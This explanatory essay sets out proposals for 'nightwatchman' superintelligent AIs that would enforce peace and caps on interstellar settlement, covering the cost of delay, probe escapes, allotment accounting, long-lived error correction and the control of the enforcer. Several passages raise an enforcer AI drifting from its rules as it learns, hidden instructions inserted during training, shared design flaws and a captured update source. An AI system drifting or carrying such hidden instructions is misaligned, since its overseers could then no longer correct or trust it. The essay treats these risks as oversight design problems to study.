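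They could also give that job to an AI. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an AI alignment researcher, proposes that leading powers such as the United States and China build a superintelligent AI whose only task is to keep the peace. It would stop invasions and large terrorist attacks, prevent anyone from building a comparable AI that it could not vet, and block premature claims to space. The post argues that if a treaty in 1700 had given England the whole Milky Way outside Earth in exchange for Canada, nobody should honour it today, because the powers that signed it did not represent later generations or understand what they were giving up. If Singapore now bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to settle it, the AI would stop the probes.

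The author has no worked-out account of how parts of space should later open to claims. A commenter adds that any bargain depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps their present property and nobody goes to war. Stars have no owners yet, so the drafters might have to settle the hardest questions at the start. Each actor could get a fixed allotment by default and then negotiate for something better.

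If a probe escapes, catching it is hard. If it leaves for the nearest star at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a pursuer travelling at 99 per cent would have to leave within about five months to get there first. If both were headed for Andromeda, the pursuer could leave 250,000 years later and still arrive first. But an escaped probe with self-replicating machines could stop at a nearby star, build defences, and launch more probes from there.

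### What waiting costs

While the parties negotiate, the expansion of the universe carries roughly three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, as Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe*. A signal sent today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, those now within 16.5 billion light-years. That distance shrinks by about one light-year a year, so the yearly loss is about one part in 5 billion.

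| Delay before departure | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

The proportions are much the same for any travel speed above about 2 per cent of the speed of light. They are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord describes that model as well supported but not settled.

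Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, the speed of the probes or the quality of what people do in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a century of negotiation would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of permanent disaster by more than one in 50 million. Delay loses an enormous number of stars, since thousands become unreachable every second, but even a tiny increase in the chance of failure also carries an enormous expected loss.

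This reasoning applies to humanity as a whole, but a single actor that waited while its rivals left could lose nearly everything within reach. Waiting therefore loses little only if a binding rule makes everyone wait. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, supports delaying large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open. The arithmetic supports delaying interstellar departures more clearly than delaying industry around the Sun, where a long delay would deprive people alive now of much more.

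### Why one escape matters

Suppose each departure has a chance p of getting past the checks, and that these failures are independent. The chance that at least one of n departures escapes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − e^(−np)

With a million departures and a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of escapes, np, is 1, and the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent.

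| Failure rate per departure | 1 million departures | 1 billion departures |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | virtually certain |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A million departures is not an extreme number. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, cheap, reusable rockets might increase Earth launches from hundreds a year to hundreds a day. If interstellar departures ever reached 300 a day, they would total a million in about nine years.

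An escaped probe matters because its descendants would also be free of the rules. If they spread unopposed at half the speed of light, they could reach about two million stars in 1,000 years. They could take unclaimed stars much more easily than defended ones, so the damage would depend on how much of the galaxy was still unclaimed. The earliest departures therefore need the strictest checks. Once settlers who obey the rules occupy most of the galaxy, an escape would threaten the balance of power much less, although it could still lead to mass suffering or a galaxy-wide disaster.

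### How the nightwatchman would work

The name of the enforcer that Forethought proposes comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects property, enforces contracts, defends its people and does nothing else. A supplement to *AI 2040* mentions the idea in passing, and Forethought developed it in more detail:

1. Before any probe leaves, people decide on the nightwatchman's design and rules, even if this delays departure. Ideally they wait until technology has almost stopped improving, because they will then know which dangers it has to prevent.
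2. When the probe founds a colony, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage there. It monitors industry and makes sure that any new superintelligent AI either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
3. It stops the colonists from seizing other people's property, from doing anything that could destroy the universe, and from creating suffering on an astronomical scale. To do this, it or a trusted delegate probably has to audit how the colony uses its computers and other resources.
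4. It lets no probe leave unless the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman. It also blocks launches that break rules against wasteful racing.
5. If people in different star systems make a contract, they can ask their nightwatchmen to enforce it. This would solve Earl and Andy's problem, since a nightwatchman in Andromeda could make Andy keep his side of the deal. Nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone.
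6. Legitimate authorities can send updates, for example after a vote to add a prohibition or after someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

The second step is the most demanding because the nightwatchman has to keep up with a growing colony. Suppose the nightwatchman starts ten times as strong as the colonists, but its industry doubles every nine months and theirs doubles every eight. The colonists would catch up after about 20 years. They would catch up with a fixed arsenal much sooner, so the nightwatchman would need either a guaranteed share of the colony's growth or the power to slow that growth.

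The fourth step spreads the rules. If every colony has a working nightwatchman that checks every launch, every later colony will have one too, however far settlement extends. If the nightwatchman in one colony fails, all the colonies descended from that colony may be unsupervised.

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might eventually switch themselves off, once settlers have reached every available star system and the galaxies have drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to another. Ord estimates that the galaxies will be isolated in about 150 billion years. New stars may keep forming until the universe is between 1 trillion and 100 trillion years old, so supervision might cover between 0.15 and 15 per cent of that time.

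Switching off would suit a ban on destroying the universe better than a power cap. Gravity will keep the galaxies of the Local Group, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, within reach of one another. An actor there could still try to dominate its neighbours after the rest of the universe had moved out of reach, so a cap would still be needed. Forethought also acknowledges that switching off would do nothing to prevent mass suffering.

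### Counting shares across places that cannot compare notes

Forethought's rules protect property but don't limit how much one owner may have. An actor could settle one unclaimed star after another without breaking any rule and end up with most of a galaxy. To enforce a cap on shares, the nightwatchmen would also need to know who controls each colony, how much that actor holds elsewhere, and how much everyone else holds, and news of distant holdings would always be out of date.

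Suppose people have settled 100 star systems, the limit is 20 per actor, and one actor has 19. Two of its colonies are 100 light-years apart, and each prepares to settle one more system. The nightwatchman at each colony checks its latest records, counts 19 and approves. The actor now has 21, and word of each approval will take a century to reach the other nightwatchman. If ten colonies did this, the actor would have 29. The nightwatchmen also could not rely on the order of the claims without first agreeing on a common clock, because relativity gives no universal order to two events when light cannot travel between them in the time that separates them.

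A cap set as a share of a changing total is harder still to enforce. If the cap were 20% and a distant owner abandoned 20 of the 100 systems, an actor with exactly 20 would hold a quarter of the remaining 80 and be in breach. The news would reach nightwatchmen near the abandoned systems long before it reached the others, so for years they would reach different conclusions about whether the actor was in breach. Once the news had spread, several of them might each make the actor hand four systems to someone else, although four in total would have been enough.

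A fixed allotment avoids these problems because each nightwatchman only has to check its own colony. Each founding actor could leave the solar system with permission to settle, say, 1,000 named stars. A colony could use some of its allotment and give the rest to the colonies it founds, as long as

amount used + amount given away ≤ amount received

If every nightwatchman enforces this rule, the actor's colonies can never settle more than 1,000 stars in total, even if they never communicate. Engineers who run a sales database at several sites sometimes use a similar method, allotting each site part of the remaining stock so that it can make sales without contacting the others.

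Allotments would also need rules for missing probes and for sales. A parent colony might want to reuse the allotment of a missing probe that was only late. Each allotment could have an expiry date, after which the probe could no longer use it and the parent could safely reissue it. If one actor sold part of its allotment to another, the seller's nightwatchman would have to cancel that part before the buyer's nightwatchman accepted it. To stop a buyer from exceeding the cap through many small purchases in different places, the treaty could give each actor a fixed limit on purchases and let it divide that limit among its colonies in the same way.

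The drafters would also have to name the galaxies carefully, because the number within reach depends on how fast probes can travel. A 20 per cent cap on the 20 billion galaxies that light could reach would allow each actor 4 billion. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, probes could reach only about 20 million, so one actor could take all of them without using up its allotment. Giving every actor the same share at each distance from Earth would make the cap work at any speed.

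Allotments would not stop alliances. Two actors with 15 per cent each could agree by radio to act as one, and every nightwatchman would still find its own colony's authorization valid. Detecting the alliance would require reading messages and judging loyalties, which is much more surveillance than measuring sunlight or counting stars.

### How a rule could last for billions of years

Any rule meant to last this long has to stay intact after being copied many times. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the best extended discussion of how this could work. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, unlike human memory or custom, digital information can last almost indefinitely without changing, because computers can copy a file exactly and error correction can repair damage before it accumulates.

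The simplest kind of error correction stores several copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year, and a machine compares the copies once a year and repairs any that disagree. With three copies, the vote on a bit is wrong only if at least two of its copies flip in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. The table shows the results for a rulebook of a billion bits, about 125 megabytes, over 10 billion years.

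| Copies | Chance that the vote on a bit is wrong in a given year | Expected errors in the whole rulebook over 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 30 million |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 100 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.0004 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | about a billionth |

Each extra pair of copies reduces the errors by a factor of several hundred thousand. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so colonies would have to store them far apart and in different ways to prevent a single explosion or software fault from damaging most of them.

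Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the same idea to the AI systems that carry out the rules. An institution could store copies of its founding AI and use them to check later versions or replace any that had drifted. It could also ask the founding AI how to interpret a rule in cases its founders had not foreseen. *Weak point in most important century lock in* similarly concludes that a society could stay stable for billions of years if enough of it were digital.

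Even if the text is preserved exactly, the nightwatchman could come to apply it differently. It has to stay stronger than a colony that keeps inventing things, so it may have to learn, and learning could change how it understands its rules. The stored original could check the newer version, but might not understand what that version had learned. This is another reason to delay departure until technology has almost stopped improving, since the nightwatchman would then have much less to learn.

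### Bugs, bad rules and surveillance

If every nightwatchman had the same hidden flaw, every colony could fail in the same way. Forethought suggests using several very different designs to enforce the same rules, but admits that more designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every colony fails. With ten designs shared equally among the colonies, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least a tenth of the colonies fail, but the chance that more than half fail is about one in five billion.

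The choice between one design and several depends on which danger matters most. If a single rogue colony could destroy the universe, one thoroughly tested design would be safer. Several designs would be better for a cap on power, which could survive the loss of a tenth of the colonies as long as they did not all come under one actor's control. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and all of the future, to be far below one. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. If settlers occupied all of them, the chance of failure at each star would have to be well below one in 10²¹. Extra copies could protect the stored rules that well, but they would not protect against a design mistake, because every copy would contain it.

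A bad rule could also last as long as a good one. Forethought accepts that launching the nightwatchmen would lock in a great deal, but argues that alternatives, such as giving a wise AI control over every important decision in each star system, would lock in more. It warns that rules that were too broad could prevent moral progress, while rules that were too narrow or too easy to change would let people evade them. The argument about alternatives is stronger for a ban on destroying the universe, which almost everyone will always want, than for a cap of 20 per cent, which depends on guesses about how strong defenders will be. Those guesses may be wrong.

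The nightwatchman might have to monitor every large factory in every star system. Some people would value the future less for that reason alone, because constant monitoring conflicts with their ideas of freedom or privacy. Forethought answers that the nightwatchman should watch only for galactic-scale harms and let colonists govern themselves in everything else. It could be relaxed about a few people avoiding taxes but strict about anyone who might be able to trigger vacuum decay.

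Much of a cap would be relatively easy to check in this limited way. A nightwatchman could measure a colony's collectors and waste heat without knowing what its computers were running, but it would have to examine the computations to detect suffering in digital minds. Forethought also refers to research on "structured transparency", which tries to build systems that reveal only an agreed piece of information. Such a system might reveal only whether a factory was within its energy limit.

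### Updates that arrive late or out of order

People could correct bad rules by sending updates, but distance makes this difficult. Suppose one update raises a colony's limit and a later one cancels the increase. If the first travels by a slow relay and arrives after the second, a simple nightwatchman might apply them in the order they arrived and leave the higher limit in place. Numbering the updates would fix this if the nightwatchman applied each one only after it had all the earlier ones. But one lost message would then block every later correction, so senders would have to repeat old updates.

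Even if applied in the right order, updates would take effect at different times in different places. News of a debate about a stricter limit would reach distant colonies before news of the result, so colonists who expected the limit to fall could expand as much as the old one allowed in the meantime.

Voting would also be very slow. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light-years from Earth. Sending out a question, collecting the votes and announcing the result would take three crossings, or about 225,000 years, and a vote that included Andromeda would take about 7.5 million years. Ord calculates that settlers who travel more than half of the maximum reachable distance can never send a report home, so settlers in seven-eighths of the reachable volume could not vote.

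Forethought expects that updates will rarely be needed, because scientists will probably have discovered the main physical dangers before anyone leaves the solar system. This reasoning does not apply to a cap, since people may change their minds about what limit is fair even after they have learned all the relevant physics. The drafters could include the most likely corrections from the start, for example by letting each colony's allotment rise on a fixed schedule unless its nightwatchman detects a specified danger.

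### Who writes the rules, and who controls the enforcer

The first states to have advanced AI will probably write the rules, and billions of people, including everyone not yet born, will have no say. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the major powers first agree on a written description of the AI's duties, then inspect its training closely enough to be confident that nobody has added a secret instruction. Any later change would need their consensus. The description would not name particular countries, because a country that matters now may not in a hundred years.

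Disputes about unclear rules could go to a panel, much as courts interpret laws today. The author also suggests that the AI could work out a fair bargain between the powers, weighted by how much power each has. That would be a poor way to settle disputes about a power cap, because the largest actor would have the most influence over how the limit on its own size was interpreted. A commenter doubts that states would accept an impartial judge, since powerful countries have rarely deferred to one even when suitable people were available.

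Another problem, which better drafting cannot fully remove, is that the nightwatchman would have the kind of dominance that a power cap is meant to prevent, as would Stone's single large enforcer. Its defenders can reply that it would have no ambitions of its own and could act only on a short list of rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe similar "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that both sides could verify and that would enforce an agreement between them. They warn that such an agreement might last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it.

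Each nightwatchman would dominate only one star system, but all of them might accept updates from the same source. Anyone who captured that source could rewrite the rules everywhere and, under a cap that counts everything under common control, would hold 100 per cent of the power. Refusing all updates would remove this danger but make every mistake permanent. As a compromise, nightwatchmen could accept an update only if many independent authorities had approved it, and require far more approvals for updates that gave them new powers than for updates that took powers away.

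On Earth, the peacekeeping AI could be split into one system that decides what to do, another that checks that the decision is within the rules, and a third that carries it out. Alternatively, the United States and China could each build an enforcer to oversee the other country and its allies. Either arrangement would be harder to maintain aboard a small probe, where one fault or one successful attack might affect all the systems at once.

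Forethought does not think anyone should trust a government with this kind of surveillance today, because tools built to catch terrorists can also be used against political opponents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits. Forethought says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules. Those guarantees would be harder to get for a cap on shares than for Forethought's shorter code, because the nightwatchman would also have to decide who really controls each colony.
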